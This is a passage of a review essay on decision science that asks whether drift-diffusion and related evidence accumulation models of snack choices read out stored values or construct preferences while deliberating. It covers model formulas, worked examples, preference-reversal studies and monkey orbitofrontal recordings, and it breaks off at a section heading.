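# Whether evidence accumulation constructs preferences or reads out stored values

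## What is in dispute, and the model both sides use

In evidence accumulation models of decision-making, a person adds up noisy samples of support for each option until the total reaches a threshold, and then chooses. Psychologists use these models for perceptual judgements, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving, and for choices based on what people like. The models describe behaviour well in both settings, but researchers disagree about what the samples represent when people choose by preference.

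A person choosing between a bag of crisps and a chocolate bar hesitates for a couple of seconds and takes the chocolate. Twenty minutes later she faces the same choice and takes the crisps. Perhaps she has always liked chocolate slightly better, but her sense of her own liking is noisy, so she sometimes picks the crisps by accident. On this account, called fixed-value read-out, her liking is settled and deliberation only averages out the noise. Or perhaps she had no ranking of the two snacks until she started thinking about them, and the second time she happened to think about salt, in which case deliberation produces the liking. There are also intermediate positions, for instance that she stores memories of each snack and computes an overall value from whichever ones come to mind.

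Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, contrast two explanations for inconsistent choices. Researchers usually attribute them to unspecified noise in recalling values from memory. But if people construct values as they decide, a choice that seems random may accurately reflect what the person valued at that moment.

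### The snack task

Much of the evidence comes from one experimental design with small variations. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) reanalysed six studies that used it. Hungry participants first see snack foods one at a time and report how much they would like to eat each one. Four of the studies used a numerical liking scale. The other two used an auction in which participants bid the most they would pay, under rules that make an honest bid the best bid. The rating or bid is the item's stated value. Participants then see the snacks in pairs and pick the one they would rather eat at the end of the session, and the experimenters record each choice and how long it took. To make the choices count, experimenters can pick one choice at random and give the participant that snack, as they did in *The hippocampus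 supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, a brain-imaging study.

Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues analysed data from 30 people who priced 60 snacks between $0 and $3, then each made 210 choices between pairs of them. Every snack came up seven times, and 60 of the pairs came up twice. Participants chose faster when the two prices were far apart, but they chose the snack they had priced higher on only 64% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

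Economists and psychologists call choices like these stochastic, meaning that an observer can predict only the probability that a person will choose each option. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, who offered people the same gambles up to 14 times over several weeks. Each gamble carried a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize of at least 5 cents. One participant never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16. Between those prizes, his acceptance rate rose from 7% to 93%.

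Calling choices "stochastic" describes the data without specifying the cause. A choice can look random because of noise in the person's brain, or because it depends on something the experimenter did not measure, such as what the person was thinking about.

### The drift-diffusion model, step by step

The standard accumulation model for a choice between two options, such as the snacks, is the drift-diffusion model (DDM), which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978.

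Once the two snacks appear and the person has had a moment to identify them, accumulation begins from zero. At each instant she draws a sample of evidence, which is positive if it favours the left snack and negative if it favours the right one. The samples vary around an average, and a running total adds them up. The average speed at which the total moves is the drift rate, *v*. Modellers usually make it proportional to the difference between the snacks' stated values, so the total moves faster towards a snack she strongly prefers. She chooses the left snack when the total reaches +*a* and the right one when it reaches −*a*. The distance *a*, called the bound, represents caution, since a person with a higher bound needs more evidence before choosing.

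Non-decision time is the time the participant takes to see the items and to move her hand to press a key. The model adds it to the decision time to give the recorded response time. In their own model, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen fixed the time for seeing the items at 0.3 seconds.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), a paper on inferring what people want from their choices and response times, uses the simplest version of the model. The noise has a variance of 1 per second, and the drift rate stays constant throughout a decision. Two formulas follow:

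P(upper option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

mean decision time = (*a* / *v*) × tanh(*av*)

The upper option is the one at +*a*, here the left snack. The first formula gives the chance of choosing it, which follows an S-shaped curve. When the two snacks are equally good, *v* is zero and the chance is 50%. As *v* grows, the chance approaches 100% but never reaches it, so in the model the less-liked snack always has some chance of being chosen.

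In the second formula, tanh(*av*) is the probability of ending at the upper bound minus the probability of ending at the lower one. Multiplying it by *a* gives the average position of the running total when it stops, and dividing that position by the average speed, *v*, gives the average time. At *v* = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so the mean decision time takes its limiting value, *a*². This is the longest mean time for a given bound, so in the model decisions are slowest on average when the options differ least in value.

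Some worked values show what each quantity does:

| Drift rate *v* | Bound *a* | Chance of upper option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 s |

The people in the third and last rows both choose the upper option 88% of the time, although one has a strong preference and little caution and the other has a weak preference and a lot of caution. From choices alone, experimenters can estimate only the product *av*. They record response times so that they can estimate preference and caution separately. This takes many trials because single decision times vary widely. By the variance formula in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), a person with *a* = 1 and no preference takes one second on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 seconds.

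Neither formula specifies where *v* comes from. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper on recovering preferences from noisy choices, takes the read-out interpretation, treating the DDM as a way of generating random choices and response times from a fixed utility function. But the formulas require only some value of *v* on each trial, which could be the difference between two stored likings or a difference the person constructed a moment earlier.

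In experiments on perception this hardly matters, because the experimenter controls the evidence. Stone (2014), in *Using reaction times and binary responses to estimate psychophysical performance*, gives essentially the same two formulas for the moving-dots task. The drift rate in that task is the observer's sensitivity multiplied by the percentage of dots moving in the same direction, which the experimenter sets. No such number is available for how much more a participant likes crisps than chocolate. The nearest substitute is the participant's own rating, and the dispute is partly about whether that rating reports a settled liking. So when a DDM with drift rates taken from ratings fits the snack data, the fit shows that ratings carry information about choices, but not that ratings or choices read out a stored value.

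The model makes one assumption that bears on the dispute, which is that samples err independently of one another. Adding up samples removes noise only if this is true. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues point out that the assumption is reasonable for moving dots, since the noise in the visual signal fades quickly, but they doubt it holds for food. If a person thinks about salt throughout a decision, every sample is biased towards the crisps, and sampling for longer will not remove the bias.

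### Where the construction claim comes from

The idea that people construct their preferences comes from behavioural decision research, the experimental study of how people judge and choose. Its classic evidence does not involve response times. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of experiments in which researchers asked for the same preference in different ways. Standard theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, which means that the order of someone's preferences should not depend on the method of asking, just as the heavier of two stones is heavier on both a pan balance and a spring scale.

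The preferences people express depend on how they are asked, sometimes strongly. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the same people named their lowest selling price for each bet, they priced the second bet higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second, a pattern called preference reversal.

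The economists Grether and Plott listed thirteen possible objections to the finding, including that participants might behave oddly around psychologists. They designed experiments to discredit it, but the preference reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced most of the effect to people overpricing the long shot. Their explanation is that an answer in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts, so payoffs count for more in pricing than in choosing. In a related experiment that Slovic describes, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money.

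Slovic concluded that people do not read such preferences off a "master list". He opened his paper with a passage in which Tversky and Thaler use three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which matches the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people perceive them imperfectly and report them with some error. The second calls them as they are, which matches the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them", which matches the view that values come into being when somebody asks. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence favoured the third view. Fixed-value read-out with noisy samples corresponds to the first view.

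Loomes and Pogrebna tested whether noise alone, without any construction, could produce the reversals. Their study used 184 people and two bets, an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50, and estimated what each bet was worth to each person in two ways. In one, the person chose repeatedly between the bet and various sure sums, and the bet's value was the sum at which the choices split evenly. In the other, the person stated a value directly, four times. Only 13 people showed a reversal when values were inferred from choices, but 118 did with direct valuations, all but one of them in the classic direction. Random error around a single settled value would not explain the results for 85 of the participants. They typically valued the £50 bet above £12, the most the safer bet could pay, yet took the safer bet all eight times they chose between the two.

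These people answered consistently within each method. Those who put a high value on one long shot also put a high value on another (a rank correlation of 0.92), but their direct valuations of a long shot barely correlated with the values inferred from their choices (0.17). Loomes and Pogrebna declined to call either set of answers the true preferences.

This is a reason for caution about the snack task, which also compares a rating or a price with a choice. A mismatch between the two could arise because deliberation creates value, or because rating and choosing draw on different but stable habits of evaluation. Slovic's claim also concerned options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, houses and surgical treatments. Familiar snacks are minor, simple choices, and if people have stored likings for anything, such snacks are a good candidate. The marketing scholar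 Itamar Simonson has argued that researchers overstate construction in general. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his work, he thinks that many demonstrations of construction result from the experimental methods combined with people's difficulty in judging absolute values, and that some preferences are inherent.

### Two meanings of "constructed"

Part of the disagreement is over the word "constructed", which Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, point out researchers use in two senses. The first is that a preference changes with the context. They argue that preferences are always constructed in this sense, because context influences nearly every part of judging and choosing. The second is that the person calculates the preference at the time of choice. This kind of construction comes in degrees, and how much people calculate depends on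 their goals, mental limits and experience.

Whether a preference varies with context is a separate question from whether it is calculated at the time of choice. A man who has long known that he likes hot soup in January and cold soup in July looks up a different stored answer in each season, so his preference varies without being calculated. If a shopper works out the price per gram of two cereals every week and always buys the cheaper one, she calculates her preference afresh each time but gets the same answer as long as the prices don't change.

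For the snack task, this means that observing only whether choices vary does not test the dispute about evidence accumulation, which is whether people calculate values while deciding or look them up. A person who switches from chocolate to crisps could be using a stored liking that depends on hunger, and one who picks chocolate every time might still be calculating its value each time.

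## Four hypotheses and what each predicts

Many researchers who look for value signals in the brain also think that the brain calculates values on the spot. Padoa-Schioppa and Schoenbaum (2015), in *Dialogue on economic choice, learning theory, and neuronal representations*, agreed that values are "computed on the fly, not 'cached' or pre-computed", although Padoa-Schioppa is known for recording monkey neurons whose firing tracks how much the animal wants an option, which sounds like evidence for read-out. The two also agreed that values respond to devaluation, as when a monkey that has eaten its fill of raisins stops working for them. A cached value would stay high until the monkey ate another raisin and found it disappointing.

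The open question is whether the calculated value is stable. The four hypotheses are that the value is the same on every occasion, that it depends on what comes to mind, that the act of deciding changes it, and that it is stable but the person doesn't know it very well.

### Fixed-value read-out

Under fixed-value read-out, each snack has a value *u* that stays the same for the whole session. Whenever snacks A and B appear together, the drift rate is

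*v* = *k*(*u*_A − *u*_B)

where *k* measures how clear the samples are. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* describes the inputs to traditional accumulation models in this way, as stationary quantities that represent each option's value in the decision maker's mind.

The neural version of the hypothesis adds a property called menu invariance. According to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, certain neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, respond to an option the same way whatever the alternatives are. This would help keep preferences transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

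*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) explains why the simplest DDM, which has constant bounds, fits awkwardly with choices between foods. Constant bounds are the best stopping rule for someone who already knows how much better one option is, but not which one. Few people know this when choosing what to eat. Constant bounds also imply that fast and slow decisions are equally accurate, where an "accurate" choice means the one the person makes more often. In many experiments, slow decisions are less accurate.

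This misfit is stronger evidence against constant bounds than against fixed values, because a DDM can combine fixed values with bounds that fall over time. Zylberberg and colleagues fitted such a DDM to the snack data.

### Value estimation

The second hypothesis keeps the settled values but makes them hard to see. In the model that Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016) analysed in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, each option has a true reward that the decision maker never observes directly. She starts with an expectation about options of this kind and revises it with every noisy sample, using Bayes' rule. Frömer, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Considering What We Know and What We Don’t Know*, write the result in a form equivalent to this:

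estimate = prior mean + [*Nτ* / (*λ* + *Nτ*)] × (sample mean − prior mean)

The prior mean is the value she expects before sampling, and *λ* is the precision of that expectation (one divided by its variance). *N* is the number of samples she has taken of the item, and *τ* is the precision of each sample. The fraction in square brackets is the weight she puts on the samples, which starts at zero and approaches one as she takes more.

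Suppose she expects a snack to be worth 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and that single samples have a standard deviation of 4. The weight on the samples is then *N*/(*N* + 4). If her samples of one snack average 8, her estimate is 6.5 after four samples and 7.25 after twelve. If her samples of another snack average 2, her estimate falls to 3.5 and then to 2.75. Extra sampling raises her estimate of the good snack and lowers her estimate of the bad one, although neither snack's true value has changed.

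The decision-maker stops sampling when the expected benefit of another sample no longer justifies the time it takes. Fudenberg and colleagues worked out what this implies for someone who doesn't know in advance how far apart the options are. If her running total of evidence is near zero early on, she hasn't learned much yet, but if it is still near zero after a long time, the options are probably about equally good and she may as well pick one. The bound, which is how far the total must be from zero before she chooses, therefore falls over time. With a time cost of 0.05 per unit and standard deviations of 1 for both the prior and the noise, their approximation gives a bound of 10/(1 + *t*), which is 10 at the start, 5 after one unit of time and 2 after four. Slower decisions are then less accurate on average, provided that her expectations about the options are correct.

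Tajima and colleagues also found that the best policy is a drift-diffusion model (DDM) with decision bounds that fall over time. A model in which people discover their values therefore leads to nearly the same mechanism as one in which they read out stored values.

The hypotheses differ in the role they give to expectations. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, model a decision maker who samples only the item she is looking at. Looking longer at an item can change her choice without changing the item's value, because the extra samples move her estimate away from her prior expectation. They fitted the model to half the trials from two snack experiments and used it to predict the other half. In the best fit, people started out expecting about 58% of the snacks' actual average rating. With an expectation that low,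 extra looking usually raises the estimate, which would explain why people tend to choose what they look at.

Frömer and colleagues tested the role of expectations by controlling how long people saw each item. In two studies, with 30 and 31 participants, pairs of consumer items alternated on the screen, one for about 500 milliseconds at a time and the other for about 200. Participants were more likely to choose the item they had seen for longer when both items were good, and less likely to choose it when both were poor. A model without expectations could not produce this reversal.

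The result is good evidence that people judge items against what they expect, but weaker evidence that a settled value lies behind the estimates. Frömer and colleagues used each participant's earlier ratings as the true values, so their test assumed settled values. They also say that the reversal fits theories in which the brain rescales values to the range on offer. Their model does not easily explain why people choose faster when both options are good, a common finding that also appeared in their own data.

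Ratings may themselves be estimates. Polania and colleagues (2019) modelled valuation as inference by a system with limited capacity, and their model explained the variability of both ratings and choices. If they are right, neither an inconsistent rating nor an inconsistent choice shows that the value has changed.

### Construction from stable ingredients

The third hypothesis drops the stored overall value and keeps its parts. Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend developed in the early 1990s, is the best-known version. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, describe a car buyer who thinks about quality for a while, then about running costs, then about quality again. At each moment she compares the cars on whichever attribute she has in mind, and the comparison nudges her preference. Two equations express this:

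**V**(*t*) = **C M W**(*t*)

**P**(*t* + 1) = **S P**(*t*) + **V**(*t* + 1)

**M** is a table of how good she thinks each option is on each attribute. **W**(*t*) holds the attribute weights at time *t*, 1 for the attribute she is attending to and 0 for the rest. **C** compares each option with the average of the others. The product, **V**(*t*), gives each option's valence, which is its momentary advantage or disadvantage.

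The second equation describes the accumulation. **P** is the running preference for each option, and **S** sets how much of that preference carries over to the next moment and how strongly the options suppress one another. In Roe and colleagues' simulations, 94% of each option's preference carried over at each step.

The entries in **M** are stable, while **W** changes from moment to moment as attention jumps between attributes. Roe and colleagues assumed that each jump is independent of the last and that the probability of attending to each attribute stays constant. They noted that attention can linger in Adele Diederich's version of the theory.

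Decision by sampling breaks value down further, into comparisons with remembered amounts. In *Process Tracing, Sampling, and Drift Rate Construction*, Stewart and Mullett give the example of a person working out what £100 is worth to her. She compares it with other sums that come to mind, such as £10, £17, £30 and £240. £100 is larger than three of the four, so she behaves as if its value were 3/4. If she had been pricing holidays and had £60, £150, £400 and £900 in mind, £100 would be larger than only one of them and its value would be 1/4. On this account, she remembers amounts and can tell which of two is larger, but she stores no value for £100.

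Ungemach, Stewart and Chater tested the idea on shoppers leaving a campus supermarket, who swapped their receipts for a choice between two lotteries. One offered a small chance of £1.50 and the other a larger chance of 50p. When more prices on the receipt fell between 50p and £1.50, the two prizes should have seemed further apart in rank, and shoppers did choose the riskier lottery more often. Their total spending did not predict the choice. The effect may be fragile, since Stewart and Mullett cite a failure to replicate it for choices between earlier and later payments.

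They also acknowledge a weakness. If a person makes only a few comparisons, each one should shift her valuation by a large step, but neural recordings suggest a value signal that is noisy from moment to moment and fairly stable on average. They propose combining the two approaches, with comparisons setting the drift rate of a diffusion process.

The construction and value estimation hypotheses are more alike than their names suggest. Tajima and colleagues list thinking about a dish's features one after another as a possible source of noise in the samples. If a person's attribute weights have a constant average, then all the samples she could draw have a fixed average too, which a supporter of value estimation can call her true value. The two hypotheses clearly differ only when that average changes.

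### Value revision

The fourth hypothesis is that deciding changes the value that will guide later decisions. Zylberberg and colleagues use a simple rule to detect such changes. After each choice,

*u*_chosen → *u*_chosen + *δ* and *u*_rejected → *u*_rejected − *δ*

where *δ* is the size of the change. Fixed-value read-out is the special case in which *δ* is zero.

The idea is older than accumulation models. In the 1950s Leon Festinger argued that people feel discomfort after a hard choice and relieve it by coming to like what they chose. Psychologists call this shift choice-induced preference change. In Festinger's account, the value changes after the decision. It could also change during deliberation, if the person thinks of something she had overlooked, such as how salty the crisps are, and remembers it the next time. Zylberberg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which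 of these happens.

A standard DDM cannot produce either kind of change, because its inputs are fixed. Value revision is still hard to test, because value estimation and construction can produce similar changes. Someone who learns more about her fixed liking for crisps while choosing (estimation) will also rate them differently afterwards, and so will someone who is still thinking about salt (construction).

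### Why a good fit decides so little

A small example with invented numbers shows how two of the hypotheses can produce the same data. Snack A beats snack B by 2 points on taste and loses by 1 on health. Anna attends to taste 60% of the time and to health the other 40%, switching at random from moment to moment. Her mean drift rate is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8

Ben reads out a stored difference of 0.8 without ever thinking about taste or health. If both have a bound of 1 and a total noise variance of 1 per second, the DDM formulas give each of them an 83% chance of choosing A and a mean decision time of 0.83 seconds.

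Anna's switching adds noise, but the noise would not reveal the switching. If she picks an attribute afresh every 50 milliseconds, and also has the same noise as Ben, the switching adds about 0.11 to the variance per second. But nobody observes the noise directly, and modellers set its variance to 1 by convention. They would divide Anna's drift rate and bound by about 1.05, record them as 0.76 and 0.95, and find that fixed-value read-out fits her data very well.

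This works because Anna switches quickly and independently. If she stayed on one attribute throughout each decision, she would choose A only 64% of the time, taking 0.50 seconds on average to choose A and 0.75 seconds to choose B. Even the slower B choices would not identify her, since falling bounds also make the less common choice slower.

Now suppose Anna reads a leaflet about heart disease and taste's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Her mean drift rate becomes

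0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1

She now chooses A 45% of the time, although her opinion of each snack's taste and healthiness hasn't changed. If Ben's stored difference is fixed, he still chooses A 83% of the time after reading the same leaflet. An experiment that shifts attribute weights can therefore reveal a difference between them that a fit to ordinary choices would miss. Defenders of fixed-value read-out can reply that the leaflet changed Ben's stored value, much as a large meal would. That is a fair reply for hunger, but if they give it for every change of context, their hypothesis no longer predicts anything.

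The equivalence holds beyond these numbers because the leading construction model, decision field theory, contains the leading read-out model, the standard DDM, as a special case. Busemeyer and Townsend (1992) wrote the drift rate of the two-option version of the theory as *d* − *sx*, where *d* is the mean difference in valence, *x* is the current running total and *s* is a rate of growth or decay. When *s* is zero, the drift rate is constant and the theory reduces to the standard DDM.

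Fudenberg and colleagues proved two results that further limit what a fit can show. If the running total may follow any random process, some model of the DDM type fits any possible pattern of choices and response times. The standard form of noise removes that freedom, but even then, essentially any shape of bound is optimal for some way the cost of time could vary. Unless those costs are known, showing that people decide as an optimal estimator would is therefore not much evidence for value estimation.

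Models with quite different assumptions reproduce the same basic behavior. *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* reports simulations of a value-estimation model in a snack task. Like people, the simulated decision makers chose the better snack more often and more quickly when the snacks differed more in value, a pattern the DDM also produces.

The same problem affects a narrower question, whether people combine an option's attributes into one value before comparing options or compare the options attribute by attribute. Lee, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *Risky decisions are influenced by individual attributes*, say that most standard experiments cannot distinguish the two procedures because they predict such similar behaviour. To separate them, they designed a task in which forty men each made 240 choices between gambles such as a 90%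 chance of €20 and a 30% chance of €60. Both are worth €18 on average, but the 90 is the largest number on the screen. If people first reduce each gamble to its expected value, a standout number should not affect their choices.

It affected the choices, the response times and the path of the mouse to the answer. The best model for the group combined comparisons of separate attributes with a comparison of overall expected value. This supports one part of the construction hypothesis, that attributes enter the decision separately. It doesn't show that preferences are unstable, because the weights on the attributes could be the same every time.

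### Tests that could separate them

To tell the hypotheses apart, experimenters have to change something or follow the same values over time, and they also need further assumptions. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) argues that in experiments comparing choices with valuations, every test of stable preferences also tests some assumption about noise. If preferences are stable and the noise is identical in both tasks, the share of people who choose the safer gamble should equal the share who value it more highly. If the noise is merely symmetric, the two shares can differ somewhat even when preferences are stable.

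The predictions of value estimation depend most on whether people carry their estimates over from one choice to the next. The model of Tajima and colleagues starts each choice from the prior, so earlier choices don't affect later ones, and the predictions for a repeated pair are the same as under fixed-value read-out. But a person who has just spent two seconds working out how much she likes a snack presumably remembers some of the result. If she does, her choices will depend on her earlier ones, much as they would under value revision, even though her true values stay fixed.

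The construction hypothesis needs a similar assumption about how attribute weights change over time. If the weights drift over minutes, choices made close together in time will resemble each other, but if they fluctuate quickly around a constant average, nothing carries over between trials.

Zylberberg and colleagues used the first two tests below. In the reverse-order test, an analyst applies the revision rule to the trials in their true order and then backwards, and checks which order fits better. In the ratings test, the analyst checks whether the gap between a person's ratings of the chosen and rejected items grows after the choice, an effect called spreading of alternatives.

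| Test | Fixed-value read-out | Value estimation | Construction from stable ingredients | Value revision | Hypotheses it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same pair | Agreement is the same however far apart the repeats are | The same, unless estimates carry over; then closer repeats agree more | Closer repeats agree more if attribute weights drift slowly | Closer repeats agree more, because fewer other choices intervene | Estimation with carry-over, construction with slow drift, and revision |
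| Reverse the trial order | Both directions fit equally well | True order fits better only if estimates carry over | True order fits better if weights drift away from where they were during rating | True order fits better | The same three |
| Compare ratings before and after | No spreading beyond what noisy ratings produce | Real spreading if later ratings use what the person learned while choosing | Real spreading if the attributes she considered stay in mind | Real spreading | The same three |
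| Measure value during the choice | Value is steady and only the running total moves | The estimate moves from the prior towards the true value | Momentary value follows the attribute in mind | The gap in value widens before the choice, or only after it | Estimation and revision during deliberation; read-out and revision after the choice |
| Alter memory | Little change if the overall value survives | Poorer memory makes estimates less certain and closer to the prior | Choices shift towards whatever the person recalls | Earlier choices have less lasting influence | Estimation and construction, if the change only makes memory worse |
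| Alter the option set | Preference between A and B stays the same | True values stay the same, but estimates can shift with expectations | Preference between A and B can reverse | No immediate change | Read-out and revision; estimation and construction when the shift is small |
| Alter gaze | No effect, unless looking at an item amplifies its samples | Longer looks help above-average items and hurt below-average ones | Looking at an attribute raises its weight | Any effect lasts into later choices | Estimation and read-out with amplified samples, if people expect items to be worth little |

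## How well fixed values account for choices

Fixed-value read-out predicts many choices from few numbers. Fifty snacks form 1,225 pairs. If each snack has one settled value, then 50 values, a bound and a few other settings should predict how often a person picks each snack in every pair and how long each choice takes. A rival hypothesis has to predict choices better than this, or predict something that fixed values rule out.

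### One value difference per pair

Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, ran what they believed was the first test of the model on choices of this kind. Eight Caltech students who had not eaten for three hours rated 50 snacks from −2 to 2, then made 750 choices between snacks with different ratings. Each pair of pictures appeared for a fiftieth of a second, and the students answered by looking left or right. They did the experiment twice, once choosing only when they were sure and once choosing as fast as they could.

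When unhurried, participants chose the higher-rated snack 83% of the time and took 0.57 seconds on average. When hurried, they chose it 76% of the time and took 0.43 seconds. Unhurried choices took 0.62 seconds when the ratings differed by one point and 0.52 seconds when they differed by four.

Milosavljevic and colleagues estimated the drift rate separately for each size of rating difference. A linear relationship with the rating difference explained 99% of the variation in drift rate without time pressure and 95% with it. Time pressure lowered the bound by about 40% but barely changed the effect of one rating point on the drift rate, which was 0.123 without pressure and 0.127 with it. Fixed values predict this pattern, because a hurried person should require less evidence before choosing but still like each item as much.

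But the value difference alone was not enough. The simplest DDM fitted worse than a seven-parameter version in which the starting point, non-decision time and drift rate could vary from trial to trial. Among unhurried trials with the same rating difference, the standard deviation of the drift rate averaged 0.129, slightly more than the effect of one rating point on that rate. Taken at face value, these averages imply that when two snacks were one point apart, the evidence tended towards the lower-rated snack on about 17% of trials. For hurried choices the figure is 28%.

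This variation has two possible explanations. A five-point scale groups together snacks that a person likes to different degrees, so pairs with the same rating difference may differ in their underlying value difference, which is compatible with fixed values. Or the value of the same snack may change from one trial to the next, which would contradict fixed-value read-out. With 1,225 possible pairs and 750 choices per condition, few pairs came up often enough to distinguish between these explanations.

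Milosavljevic and colleagues suggested that the brain picks out a snack's features one at a time, retrieves the learnt value of each and adds them up. In this account, the brain constructs the snack's overall value from stable feature values. They did not take their good fit as evidence that overall values are stored.

### Recovering values without ratings

If ratings are a crude measure of liking, researchers can instead infer how much people like each option from their choices and decision times. In *Measuring Utility with Diffusion Models*, Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues devised a way to do this without a computer search for the best-fitting parameters.

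The DDM formula for choice probability implies that the log-odds of choosing A over B, written ℓ_AB, equal 2*av*. If the drift rate is a difference between two values, log-odds must add up along any route:

ℓ_AB = ℓ_AC + ℓ_CB

Real choice frequencies never satisfy this exactly, because each comes from a limited number of trials. The method therefore replaces each ℓ_AB with the average of ℓ_AC + ℓ_CB over every option C, including A and B themselves (an option's log-odds against itself are zero). Decision times then give the bound:

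*a*² = average over pairs of [mean decision time × ℓ / (2 tanh(ℓ/2))]

Dividing the adjusted log-odds by 2*a* gives the differences in value.

Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 82%. The log-odds are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5, but if the options had fixed values, the third would be the sum of the first two, 2.0. The closest log-odds that add up, by least squares, are 0.83, 0.83 and 1.67. If the mean decision times are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.82 seconds, the decision bound is 1, and B and A are worth 0.42 and 0.83 more than C. The fitted model predicts that the person picks A over C 84% of the time, compared with the observed 82%.

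Berlinghieri and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, 20 people learned by trial and error how often each of six Japanese characters paid a reward, from 20% to 80% of the time. They then chose from each of the 15 possible pairs eight times, without feedback. The recovered values rose almost linearly with the true probabilities, although the relationship was usually not linear for individual participants. The other experiment used blocks of six coloured squares, with each colour worth a set number of points. The recovered values again followed the true ones closely, rising slightly faster at the high end.

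The experiment with coloured squares shows that a good fit is weak evidence that values are stored. Participants saw hundreds of different blocks, so they had to work out each block's value when it appeared. A drift-diffusion model (DDM) with one value per option still described their choices well. Such a model should fit whenever people calculate about the same value for an option each time.

The method can also predict drift rates for pairs that a person never saw. Its close match to observed choices is only partly predictive, because with six options the averaging formula gives a pair's own choices a weight of one third in that pair's estimate. For pairs that never appeared in the coloured-squares experiment, there were no choices to check the predictions against.

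The fitted model also failed to capture how quickly people choose when both options are good. Berlinghieri and colleagues mention shifts of attention between the options as one possible cause. They tested the method on options with known payoffs because nobody has an independent measure of how much a person likes a snack. For snacks, the method also needs pairs that the person sees repeatedly and doesn't always decide the same way, since a choice frequency of 0% or 100% gives infinite log-odds. Machine-learning researchers have developed related methods that use response times.

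### Neurons that ignore the alternative

Choices and decision times cannot show whether the brain contains anything like these values. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues looked for them by recording from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of juice A or 4.1 drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth 4.1 times as much to it as a drop of B. Knowing these relative values, the researchers could look for "offer value cells", neurons whose firing follows the value of one of the juices on offer.

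In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) found that an orbitofrontal neuron's response to one juice usually did not depend on which other juice was offered, a property called menu invariance. They concluded that these neurons encode value rather than relative preference.

This is some of the best evidence for fixed-value read-out, but it shows that values are stable only across alternatives within a session. The relative value of two juices varies between sessions, as Padoa-Schioppa noted in *Choices, Values and Neurons* (2010). A monkey would produce the same result if it calculated the value of apple juice afresh on each trial from the juice's taste and amount and its own thirst.

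The same neurons also adapt to the range of amounts on offer. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, explain why one might expect this to make preferences unstable. Suppose juice A comes in amounts from 0 to 2 drops and juice B from 0 to 5. One drop of A is halfway up its range, so it produces the same firing as 2.5 drops of B. If the experimenter extends B's range to 10 drops, the neurons for B become half as sensitive, and one drop of A matches 5 drops of B. If monkeys chose by simply comparing firing rates, the experimenter could double the relative value of A by offering larger amounts of B.

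Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions by doubling or halving the range of amounts offered of one juice partway through. If choices came from comparing raw firing rates, the relative values of the juices should have differed by a factor of two between the two halves, but the actual ratio was 1.006. They concluded that the brain corrects for the neurons' adaptation to the range somewhere between these neurons and the choice, perhaps by adjusting the strength of connections between neurons.

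The behavioural result matters more to the dispute about values than the proposed correction does. The monkeys traded one juice for the other at the same rate even though the neural firing that represented each juice had changed, so a change in a neural value signal is not enough to show that preferences have changed. Adaptation can also make choices noisier without changing any value. *Partial adaptation to the value range* reports that adaptation is incomplete, which leaves the lowest firing rate higher in some ranges than in others. In the paper's simulations, choices became more variable when that rate rose.

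However, preferences may sometimes shift when the range of values changes. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* questions whether the brain undoes range adaptation. It links the adaptation to changes in how heavily people weigh losses, which depends on the range of gains and losses they face.

### The case against stored values in the brain

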